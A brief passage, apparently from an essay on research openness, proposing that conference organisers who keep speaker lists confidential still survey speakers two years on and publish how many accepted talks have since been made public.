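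Organisers may refuse to hand over even a coded list, especially if they have promised speakers confidentiality. They could still email their speakers two years after each conference, then publish how many talks they accepted and how many of those are now public.
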